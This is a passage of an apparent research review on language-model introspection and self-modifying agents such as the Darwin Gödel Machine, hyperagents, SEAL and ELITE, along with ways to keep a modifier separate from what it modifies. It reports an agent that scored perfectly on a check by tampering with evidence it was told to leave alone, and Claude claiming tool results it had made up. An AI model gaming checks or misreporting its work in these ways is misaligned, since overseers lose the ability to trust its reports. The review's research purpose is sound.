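Many studies of self-prediction test for privileged access, which means information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer can't. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records didn't contain.

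Song and colleagues looked for the same advantage in grammar and didn't find it. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assign to those sentences when predicting text. Once they accounted for how similar the models were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. They argue that a model predicts itself well because it predicts similar models well and is most similar to itself.

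In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. But he doesn't think the results show that a model examines its own processing.

Later results also conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no sign of privileged access. The small models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to judge claims about their own behaviour and each other's, and each judged the other as well as the other judged itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) did find that a model's own explanation of an answer was more helpful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. But the other models all came from different families, so the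 difference could be at least partly because they were unlike the model being predicted.

Another test concerns temperature, a setting that determines how randomly a model chooses its words. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models wrote a sentence at a high or low temperature and then judged which it had been. Other models judged the same sentences. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models were no better at recognising their own temperature than that of other models. However, the software that picks the words normally applies the temperature after the network has finished calculating, so the network has no direct access to the setting. The result is therefore weak evidence about the network's access to its own activations.

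Models can also describe tendencies acquired in training. Betley and colleagues trained models to prefer risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to weigh the features of options by randomly chosen amounts. The models could report these amounts fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Models without this training could not guess the amounts, and their reports correlated with the true values at only 0.10 or −0.01.

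This looks like knowledge of a mechanism, but *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the training may have both changed how the model chooses and stored a separate fact about its preferences, which the model then retrieves. Similarly, if the programmer who added rule 3 had updated NOTES at the same time, NOTES would be accurate even though nobody had derived it from SOLVE. In a system that keeps modifying itself, a later change could alter the choices and leave the stored fact out of date.

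The accuracy of a modifier's predictions matters more than whether they rely on privileged access. In the experiment with Qwen and Llama, training made the models much better at judging claims about themselves, though an outsider with the same training did just as well. This suggests that models can predict their own behaviour accurately, at least for some kinds of behaviour and with some training. But a modifier can correctly predict what a model will do without knowing anything about the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

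### Detecting an injected concept

To test whether a model can detect an internal state, researchers need to know what that state is, so Lindsey added a known one to a Claude model. He first recorded the model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represented bread. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations at one layer of the network, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

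A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order mattered because a model that mentioned bread first, under the influence of the pattern, might have inferred the injection from its own words.

With 50 randomly selected words, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most favourable injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, neither Opus 4.1 nor any other publicly released Claude model reported one.

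Lindsey tested whether the pattern simply made the model more likely to say yes. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it didn't say yes any more often. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about bread. He told it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%.

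In most trials, however, the model failed. After an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the injection was too strong, the model's output was dominated by the concept or garbled. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection.

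In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to give an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its response to a sentence. When he asked whether it had meant to say the word, it usually called it an accident. But when he injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations for the earlier sentence, it often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model's report depended on an internal state, so he could make the report false by changing that state.

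Other researchers have since repeated the injection experiment on open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compares three versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters:

| Version of the model | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as an assistant | About 40% | 42.3% |
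| After training as an assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| After training, with refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The untrained version's reports are uninformative because it claims an injection just as often when there is none. The trained version rarely reports an injection, but when it does, there is one. The researchers produced the third version by removing the pattern of activity that makes the model refuse requests. They suspected that training had also taught the model to deny having thoughts, and the result supports this.

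They also traced part of the mechanism. Some features promote the answer "no" by default, and other features that respond to a disturbance in the activations switch them off. Naming the concept depends on largely separate features in later layers. This fits the finding in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) that models can often detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete things like an apple.

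Results also vary between models in ways that are hard to explain. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), background information about introspection helped one Qwen model detect earlier injections but reduced the accuracy of the larger Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Models can sometimes detect an internal state, but they do so unreliably, and the ability depends heavily on training and wording. The injected states are also artificial, and Lindsey notes that it is unclear how the results carry over to normal use. The ability is like an alarm in the depot that sometimes goes off when someone tampers with SOLVE. The alarm would prompt EDIT to look for a fault but would not identify rule 3 as the cause.

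A model's sense of what it knows can also be separate from the knowledge itself. Anthropic found that Claude declines by default to answer questions about people, and that a feature for familiar names overrides this. The feature doesn't depend on whether Claude knows the fact in question, so it may activate when Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, in which case Claude makes up an answer.

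*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) discusses two further results on what a model can monitor. One study found that models could report on only a small part of the space of their possible activations. In the other, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) described a "J-space" inside language models. According to Zhang and colleagues, it works as a shared workspace in which a model monitors itself, recognises risks without mentioning them and reasons through several steps before it answers. Both results suggest that models have access to some of what they are currently computing, but they do not show that models know how their weights produce it.

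### Knowing which edit to make

None of these experiments asked a model which of its weights to change to alter its behaviour. In the closest one, Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence. Their activations then came closer to the pattern for aquariums than when he told them not to. The models changed their own internal state, but only in the running process. Their weights stayed the same, and a model doesn't have to know how such a change comes about to make it.

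Being able to detect a problem also doesn't mean a model can fix it. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Fonseca Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect injections and found that the models still couldn't resist the injections' influence.

Zhang and colleagues, who also designed the program that simulates itself before editing, conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning fragmentary and approximate self-knowledge limited to particular subjects. In their assessment, models know their own capabilities only partially, simulate themselves poorly and find their own errors unreliably. They see no established evidence that deployed models can read or control their own weights, which are far too numerous to fit into the text a model can process at once. They argue that a system without an accurate model of itself can't predict what its modifications will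 do.

This seems a fair summary of the experiments, but its standard is partly wrong for an editor. Their formal program has to recover its complete text, whereas EDIT needed only one fact about rule 3 to avoid its mistake. Complete access also wouldn't be enough. Anthropic's researchers had all of Claude's weights and still needed a few hours to understand the mechanisms behind a prompt of a few dozen words.

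The same research suggests, in reply to Zhang and colleagues, that an agent can learn about itself without introspection. If it has access to its code and weights, it can study them with external tools, as an engineer would. It could run a copy of its model on thousands of sums, trace the active features, change one and see what happens. Anthropic's researchers found the two paths this way, without relying on Claude's own explanation. The researchers who suppressed refusal in Gemma went further by proposing a cause, making an edit and measuring the improvement. This work shows that tools can supply the missing description, but because people did it, it doesn't show that current agents could use the tools unaided.

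Studying a copy also avoids some difficulties of self-inspection. The stored weights stay the same while the agent examines them, whereas a Gödel machine's memory changes as it constructs a proof about itself. The agent can also stop the copy at any point without stopping its own reasoning, much as a reflective procedure in 3-Lisp can examine a program that is waiting one level below.

A language model may be useful for interpreting its own activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that training a language model to interpret another model's activations usually works better when the interpreter starts as a copy of that model. This suggests that the model already contains much of what is needed to interpret itself, even if it can't express this when asked.

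Zhang and colleagues also consider external self-models, such as a file in which an agent records its capabilities and typical failures, or detectors that read particular features from its activations. They object that such descriptions are always approximate, so an agent that relied on them could damage behaviour the descriptions leave out. Human engineers face the same risk, and they reduce it by testing the modified version on tasks other than the one they meant to improve. An agent would also have to repeat at least part of its study after each change, because a description of the old weights may not fit the new ones.

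An agent that changes only its scaffold (the code, prompts, memory and tools around the model) can more easily know what it is modifying. It can read all of these as ordinary text, so it doesn't depend on the model's account of its own weights. But it still has to predict or test how the model will respond to a rewritten prompt.

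## What do current self-modifying agents change, and what do they leave fixed?

Most current self-modifying agents rewrite the scaffold around their language model and leave its weights unchanged. Many are coding agents, which write and repair software and are themselves made of code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates changes to the program an agent is working on from changes to the agent. An agent that repairs a client's website modifies itself only if it also keeps something that alters how it does later jobs, such as a note in its memory, a new order of work or new weights. The paper ranks these three kinds of target by depth, because a change to the weights can affect far more decisions than a note can and is harder to trace or undo.

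Two early systems had most of the features of later ones. In STOP (2023), a language model improved a program that improved other programs, and judged it by the solutions it led to. In Gödel Agent (2024), the same system solved tasks and modified itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it modified itself by monkey patching, or replacing parts of a program while it runs. Most later systems write a new version and start it separately, which avoids the kind of mid-patch switch that spoiled the parcel sorter's edit.

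### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite was useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice and rely on test results instead. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
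2. A fixed prompt has a language model study the parent's code and a record of its work on a task, and propose one improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A low score therefore makes an agent less likely to become a parent but doesn't remove it. The depot's rule, which keeps a change only if SCORE rises, would have discarded two of the changes that led to the best agent in one experiment, because they lowered the score at first.

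That experiment used SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. The initial agent solved 20% of the tasks, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50%. Both used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a version where the initial agent made all the changes, progress soon levelled off. A version without an archive also did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder.

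The SWE-bench tasks also guided the search, so the final score may partly reflect adaptation to those tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the best agent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages that played no part in its development. It solved 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved scaffold solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the original 19.0%. At least some of the improvements therefore carried over to other tasks and to another model.

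One of them changed the tool that the agents use to edit files, including their own. The initial tool could only overwrite a whole file. A descendant's tool replaces an exact piece of text, and makes no change if that text is missing or occurs more than once. This tool would have prevented the depot's line-counting error. In Yudkowsky's terms, this is strong self-improvement, because the improver got a better tool for making the next improvement.

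### Six systems compared

Later systems let the agent change different parts of this arrangement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) changes how the search picks parents, and Hyperagents (2026) lets the agent rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) also lets the evaluators change. ELITE, introduced in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026), chooses changes without testing the new agents on tasks. SEAL, described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), changes a model's weights instead of its scaffold.

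| System | What proposes the change | What may change | What judges it | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent from the archive, guided by a fixed prompt | The agent's code, including its prompts and tools | Coding tasks, and a check that it can still edit code | Model, tasks, guiding prompt, choice of parents |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | An agent from the archive | The agent's code | Coding tasks, with results pooled across an agent's descendants | Model, tasks, search method |
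| Hyperagents | The meta agent | The task agent and the meta agent | Scores on tasks | Model, task data, evaluator, number of rounds and, in the main runs, choice of parents |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The meta agent | Task agents, evaluators and the meta agent | Benchmarks and the current evaluators | Model, reference data, code that runs the search and computes scores |
| SEAL | The model, by writing training data and settings | The model's weights | The updated model's performance on a task | Training procedure, reward |
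| ELITE | The model, after reading the agent's code | The agent's code | The model's own review, and automatic checks that the agent works | Model, automatic checks |

### A check that one agent gamed

A fixed evaluator can still fail if the agent controls the evidence the evaluator receives. Zhang and colleagues found this in a side experiment. During long tasks, Claude sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that runs tests, when it had made up the result. They asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to solve this problem and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented these false claims.

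Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 out of 2 through real improvements. Another got a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it did this without solving the problem, by interfering with evidence that the check relied on and that it had been told to leave alone.

The agents could not rewrite the check, and the researchers had hidden it from them during self-modification. Gaming was more common without this precaution. But the evidence the check used came from the agent's own code, so it was part of the target. Gaming the check this way is closer to EURISKO's rule H59, which falsified the record of discoveries, than to an edit that makes SCORE return 10. The researchers report no sign of malicious behaviour in their agents, and gaming the check doesn't require any, because a search that rewards high scores can find such a change without any agent planning to deceive anyone.

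### How a hyperagent works

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that its task and its method of self-modification are both coding. An agent that gets better at coding should also get better at rewriting its own code. If its task were to review scientific papers, getting better at reviewing wouldn't make it a better programmer. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims for a system that can improve its method of self-modification whatever its task is.

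A hyperagent is one Python program with two parts. The task agent does the work, for example predicting whether a conference accepted a paper. The meta agent edits the program, including its own code. In the depot, SOLVE and EDIT would be in one file, and EDIT could rewrite all of it.

Both parts start out simple. The task agent sends the task to a language model once and returns the reply. The meta agent gets a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It can also read earlier versions, their results, and the number of rounds left. Each new hyperagent that runs joins an archive, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

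The rule for choosing parents gives each hyperagent the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is its score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of its working children. Suppose the three best hyperagents score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so m is 0.5. If the best one already has three children, its weight is 0.73/4, or about 0.18. If the one with 0.4 has none, its weight is 0.27. The search is therefore about one and a half times as likely to pick the weaker hyperagent, because it has explored that one less.

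A meta agent can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling, and the number and order of model calls. It can't change the model, the task data, the evaluator, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to make gaming harder and to keep the runs comparable. They accept that every real system has some fixed parts, and claim only to have made more of the system modifiable. They also report preliminary experiments in which hyperagents could change the rule for choosing parents.

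### What the five runs showed

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times, for 100 rounds per run, on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether leading machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected papers. The other was to write reward functions, which specify what a simulated four-legged robot gets rewarded for during training. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write rewards that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are the median scores on test tasks that the agents had not seen, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

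| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent frozen | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

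The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates the improvement. The evaluator counted all of the initial agent's answers as wrong because they were not in the required format. The underlying model may have been able to judge papers reasonably well from the start. Figures in a note that one hyperagent stored imply that about half the papers in its set had been accepted, so an agent that answered at random in the right format would probably score around 0.5. An existing AI reviewer designed by people scored 0.630. A score of 0.710 is a moderate improvement over both.

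The formatting problem also affects the comparison with the frozen meta agent, whose median of 0.0 suggests that in most runs it never got the task agent to answer in the right format. The comparison shows that an editable meta agent helped, but not that it would help as much once the format was right. The robotics scores are more informative because even the frozen meta agent raised the score from 0.060 to 0.213. The editable one raised it to 0.372, about twice the gain.

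Zhang and colleagues report that hyperagents did significantly better than the frozen version on both tasks (p < 0.05, Wilcoxon signed-rank test). The test compares runs in pairs. With five pairs, p can fall below 0.05 only if the test is one-sided and the hyperagents win every pair. The result is therefore consistent across the runs, but five runs can't support a very strong conclusion.

Hyperagents' advantage over the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine was not significant on either task. In robotics, hyperagents nearly always produced a robot that jumped, while the customised version often produced one that only stood tall. Still, the safer conclusion is that hyperagents roughly matched a system that people had adapted to each task, without needing the adaptation. On Polyglot, they also did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which its designers had built for coding.

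### Did the meta agent get better at improving things?

A higher task score doesn't show whether the meta agent itself has improved. Koch's suggestion for detecting a structural change was to see whether a system now learns *new* tasks differently, and Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They took hyperagents from the runs on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. The measure, imp@50, works as follows:

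1. Freeze the meta agent, so that it can't improve any further.
2. Let it produce new versions of a task agent for 50 rounds.
3. Pick the best version by its score on a validation set.
4. Subtract the starting agent's test score from that version's test score.

They also transferred the two parts separately:

| Parts transferred from earlier runs | imp@50 on mathematics grading |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
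| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the earlier runs had improved the modifier as well as what it modified. Transferring agents from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine gave an imp@50 of 0.0. These results are good evidence that some of the changes to the meta agent were useful beyond the tasks that produced them.

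But the initial grader also scored 0.0 because of its output format. So part of the 0.620 comes from making the answers readable, and the test doesn't separate this from better grading. It would have been more informative to start both meta agents with a task agent that already used the right format.

Two other results suggest a smaller effect. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, not a significant difference. So the earlier experience seems to give a head start more than a lasting advantage. The researchers also gave a transferred meta agent a good human-designed grader, and after 200 rounds the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 0.561 to 0.601. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

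The transferred meta agents had written themselves tools for tracking scores and storing notes. In one note, they wrote that an earlier version had judged papers most accurately but was too harsh. In a later one, they wrote that the newest version accepted 94% of papers, and attributed this to an overcorrection. Like NOTES in the depot, these notes are a self-description that helps to choose the next change, but the hyperagent updates them from new measurements. The scores should be accurate, but the explanations are still a language model's guesses.

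### Changing how agents are judged

The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes which results count when the search chooses a parent. An agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so this system pools the results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solved 28 of 80, while agent B solved 10 of 20 and its descendants solved 50 of 80. A's own score is higher, but its pooled results are 40% and B's are 60%, so the search favours B.

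*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing this family measure exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice the system can only estimate the measure from a limited number of tests, so it doesn't have the Gödel machine's guarantee.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further and lets agents and their evaluators improve together. This is mainly useful for tasks without a ready-made test, such as writing a good scientific paper. People have already accepted or rejected many papers, so one can test a reviewer against their decisions and then have the reviewer judge the writers.

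The search is divided into periods called epochs. During each epoch, one fixed evaluator judges every agent, while the system tests possible replacements on reference data, such as human grades or past acceptance decisions. At the end of the epoch, the best performer becomes the next evaluator. The system then deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, because a 7 from a lenient reviewer doesn't mean the same thing as a 7 from a strict one.

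The reference data prevent drift like that seen in the two modules that rewrote each other, because every evaluator has to match the same data. Iacob and colleagues show that if each measured score is within η of the true one, the new evaluator can be at most 2η worse than the best candidate. If the scores are off by up to two percentage points, for example, it can be at most four points worse. But the guarantee covers only agreement with the reference data, so the evaluators could still share any bias in those data.

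In some experiments, Iacob and colleagues also changed the test for evaluators, because they had noticed that AI reviewers tended to be too generous to AI-written papers. They collected papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human and AI authors. The standard for choosing evaluators was therefore no longer the same in every epoch, and people had decided how it should change.

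On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the share of test tasks solved to 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with fixed evaluators. Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, which solved 68.8% with a standard scaffold. On Polyglot, the share was only slightly higher, at 71.7% compared with 69.9%. In paper writing, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the final judges were a panel of AI reviewers, so it is less clear that people would have preferred the papers.

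### Choosing changes without test scores

ELITE uses no task scores in its improvement loop. In each round, a language model reads the agent's code, looks for weaknesses and proposes several improvements. The system implements each one separately, starting from the same parent. The model then compares the resulting programs, decides which new features would work together, and writes those into a single successor.

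Suppose one version of EDIT counts lines from zero and another has a new tool written for lines numbered from one. Each works by itself, but combining them would cause the depot's line-counting error. ELITE relies on the model to find such conflicts by reading the code. It also automatically checks that the successor starts, has the required interfaces and can complete a simple run. If the successor fails, the parent stays in place.

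On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin and Huxley machines reached 86.7% and 88.3%, leads of less than one task and about two tasks, respectively. ELITE tested no candidates on tasks, so its search was 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin machine's and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley machine's.

This suggests that a language model can learn enough from reading its scaffold to choose useful changes, even though it can't reliably explain its own weights. The system still needs an evaluator. The model's judgement and the automatic checks share that role, and performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the checks. ELITE has no task score to game, but a change that looks sensible and makes the agent worse could also go unnoticed until someone runs a benchmark.

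### Changing the weights

SEAL lets a language model influence its own weights. When the model receives new information, it writes a "self-edit", which consists of training examples and settings for the training procedure. If θ stands for the weights and SE for the self-edit, the update is

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE),

where SFT is supervised fine-tuning, a standard method that adjusts a model to reproduce given examples. The updated model then attempts a task, and its performance determines the reward for the self-edit. Over many repetitions, the model learns to write self-edits that lead to better performance.

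The model therefore doesn't have to specify which weights to change. It chooses what to train on, and a training procedure that it can't alter calculates the changes. This is like EDIT writing practice parcels for SOLVE instead of rewriting SOLVE's rules. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the scaffold, but SEAL allows only training data and settings.

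In SEAL, the same model writes the training data and learns from it, but *Self-Adapting Language Models* notes that two models could divide these roles. One model would then modify the other, with the same training procedure and very similar results. Whether we call this self-modification depends on where we draw the boundary of the system, as Koch argued.

### When a model writes code for its successor

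AI laboratories have a looser version of this loop. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the second.

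When a hyperagent's meta agent improves its own code, its child uses that code to make the next change. Claude's weights, by contrast, stay the same when it improves a training program, and the improvement can affect only a later model, which gets its weights from a separate training run. If we count the whole company as the system, it is modifying its own machinery, but the Claude that writes the code is not modifying itself.

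The separation gives people a chance to examine the code before they start a training run, and to test the new model before they use it. Mistakes can still carry over, since faulty training code could produce a faulty successor that then writes more of the code. Anthropic's figures don't show how much Claude speeds up this process, because not all of the merged code is for training models, and a large share of the code may contain a much smaller share of the ideas that make the next model better.

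A coding agent that could rewrite and run its own training program would combine the two arrangements. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper proposes such an agent but leaves it for future work because training a new model takes so much computing power.

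## How can designers keep the modifier apart from what it modifies?

For decades, compiler writers have built a new version of a program and started it separately, as most current self-modifying agents do. A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run, and many compilers are written in the language they translate. Such a compiler can translate its own source code, so it is both modifier and target, like EDIT when it rewrites EDIT.

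### Building the new version with the old one

One of these compilers is GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, the normal procedure builds it three times from the same source code, each time in a separate directory:

1. The compiler already on the machine builds stage 1.
2. Stage 1 builds stage 2.
3. Stage 2 builds stage 3.

The engineers can then compare stages 2 and 3, which should be identical. Stages 1 and 2 may contain different instructions because different compilers produced them, but they come from the same source code, so they should turn the same input into the same output. When given GCC's source code, stage 1 produces stage 2, and stage 2 produces stage 3. If stages 2 and 3 differ, stage 2 has probably compiled GCC incorrectly, which GCC's installation guide describes as a potentially serious bug. On a few systems the files always differ, so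 the comparison is useless there.

Working on a copy would have prevented the depot's line-counting error. The old EDIT would have written all six changes into the copy, and the new line-finding routine would not have run until someone started that copy. A comparison like GCC's would also have revealed that the two versions count lines differently. If the new EDIT had applied the same patch to a second copy of the original program, it would have made every change one line too low, and the two results wouldn't have matched.

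If the new version fails, the old one is still available, so nobody has to undo the patch step by step. But going back restores only the program. Parcels the new version sent to the wrong bay are still there, and the old version may be unable to read files the new one saved in a different format.

The method takes time and storage. After a small change, GCC can update the existing stages instead of starting again, but this checks the compiler less thoroughly. The comparison also shows only that the compiler reproduces itself consistently, so it can't reveal a mistake in the source code that affects both stages in the same way. Similarly, a copy of the parcel sorter could reproduce itself perfectly and still send heavy parcels to the wrong bay.

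### Rebuilding an agent from its specification

Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, tried a similar procedure with a coding agent. A language model first wrote a 926-word specification, which covered the agent's commands, its treatment of errors and the cycle in which it calls tools and reads the results. Monperrus gave this to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a one-line instruction to implement it in a single Python file. He then gave the resulting agent the same specification and instruction, and it wrote another agent. If s is the specification and F the process of implementing it, then

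agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀).

Monperrus checked both agents by hand and found that they met the specification. He calls the agent a fixed point of its own implementation procedure, but his evidence is weaker than GCC's comparison, because two programs can meet the same 926-word specification and differ in everything it leaves open. Both agents also send the programming work to a language model, and Monperrus reports that older or smaller models fail at the task. So the result probably depends more on the model, which the experiment didn't rebuild, than on agent₀'s code.

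He concludes that engineers should review and maintain the specification, and treat the code as something they can regenerate. An engineer can read the 926-word specification in under five minutes. This approach would address the error that began with NOTES. If the depot generated SOLVE from NOTES every time, a programmer could make rule 3 last only by writing it into NOTES, so it would be available to EDIT.

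The drawback is that a mistake in the specification then reaches every version. An omission can be just as harmful. If rule 3 had a good purpose that nobody wrote down, regenerating SOLVE would delete the rule. Monperrus suggests checking whether the specification describes each behaviour of the generated code, and having two independent models implement the same text to find ambiguities. It is unclear how well these checks work for large systems, since a long specification may contain contradictions that are hard to spot.

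Monperrus also discusses a danger Ken Thompson described in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. A malicious compiler can insert hidden code that appears in no source file into every compiler it builds. Comparing stages 2 and 3 wouldn't reveal the hidden code if both contained it. In the agent experiment, a compromised language model could affect every generation this way. Monperrus recommends fixing the model's version and recording everything it does, which would help people trace a problem but wouldn't necessarily alert them to it.

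### Waiting until a change is safe

A depot that sorts parcels day and night may not be able to shut down its software to start a new version. Kramer and Magee (1990), in *The evolving philosophers problem*, studied how to change parts of such a system while it runs. They proposed that a part should be quiescent before anyone replaces it, meaning that it is inactive and no unfinished job elsewhere still needs it.

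*Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency* (Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2017) explains why a component isn't always safe to replace when it is idle. In its example, a website's portal gets a security token from an authentication component and passes it to a processing component, which sends it to the authentication component for verification. The authentication component is idle between issuing the token and verifying it, but if someone replaces it then with a version that uses different encryption, the new version can't verify the old token.

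The depot's patch had the same problem. The routine for finding lines was idle between steps, so a check for inactivity would have allowed EDIT to replace it. Quiescence would have required EDIT to finish the patch first. But the replacement was step 3 of the patch, so the patch would have had to wait for itself to finish. EDIT would have needed to take that step out of the patch and apply it after the other five.

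Waiting for quiescence can delay an update considerably, and the system must also hold back any new work that might need the part. In *Tranquility*, Vandewoude, Ebraert and colleagues (2007) therefore proposed a weaker condition, which allows a replacement if each job in progress has either finished with the part or not yet used it. Baresi and colleagues object that this can overlook indirect connections. In their example, the portal has finished with the authentication component and the processing component hasn't started using it, so the condition permits a replacement that could make one job use both versions. They require instead that each job, including all the smaller jobs it starts, use only the old version or only the new one. This causes less disruption than quiescence, but the system must track which jobs depend on which parts.

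No procedure can determine for every update and every moment whether switching is safe, even if the new version would work correctly from a fresh start. Baresi and colleagues prove this with a program that calculates g(g(2)) and should return 0. The old g always returns 0. The new g returns 1 for an input of 2 and 0 for an input of 1, so it also gives the right result. For any other input, it runs some program h and then returns 0. If the switch happens between the two calls, the new g receives 0 from the old g and runs h. The update is safe only if h finishes, and no procedure can determine that for every h. Designers therefore have to use conditions such as quiescence, which rule out some updates that would have been safe.

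Linux uses this kind of method for live patching, which replaces functions in the kernel, the core of the operating system, without a restart. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the system switches each task to the new functions separately, when it is safe to do so. For instance, it can check that a task isn't in the middle of a function that the patch replaces. Some tasks use the old functions and others the new ones until the switch is complete, usually within a few seconds.

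None of this shows whether the new code is good. EDIT could install the endless logging rule at a safe moment, and the loop would still start with the next write.

### Having another process check the patch

In the original parcel sorter, EDIT both writes a change and applies it. The engineers could instead let EDIT write only a patch, which stays inactive until a separate program checks it.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes a strict version of this in its adaptation of the Gödel machine, where the proof checker is separate from the proof searcher. The search may go on forever, but checking a finished proof is a mechanical task that always ends. The checker's verdict records both the proof and the rewrite it covers, because otherwise a system could get approval for one rewrite and install another.

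The searcher therefore doesn't have to be reliable. A bad searcher may waste time or miss good rewrites, but a correct checker will still reject its invalid proofs. The designers could let the system rewrite the searcher quite freely, as long as the system can't change the checker or the axioms.

Proofs are rarely available for ordinary software, so the depot's checker would have to rely on simpler tests. It could require each patch to name the version it applies to, the exact text it replaces and the reason for the change. For the edit to rule 7, the stated reason would be that the rule sends the four heavy parcels to regional bays. The checker could run SOLVE on one of these parcels, record which rules it used, and find that rule 3 had sorted the parcel before SOLVE reached rule 7.

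But this works only because the checker gets its information from SOLVE. A checker that consulted NOTES would make the same mistake as EDIT, even if it ran on a different machine. A language model reviewing patches written by a copy of itself could have the same problem, since both might overlook the same things.

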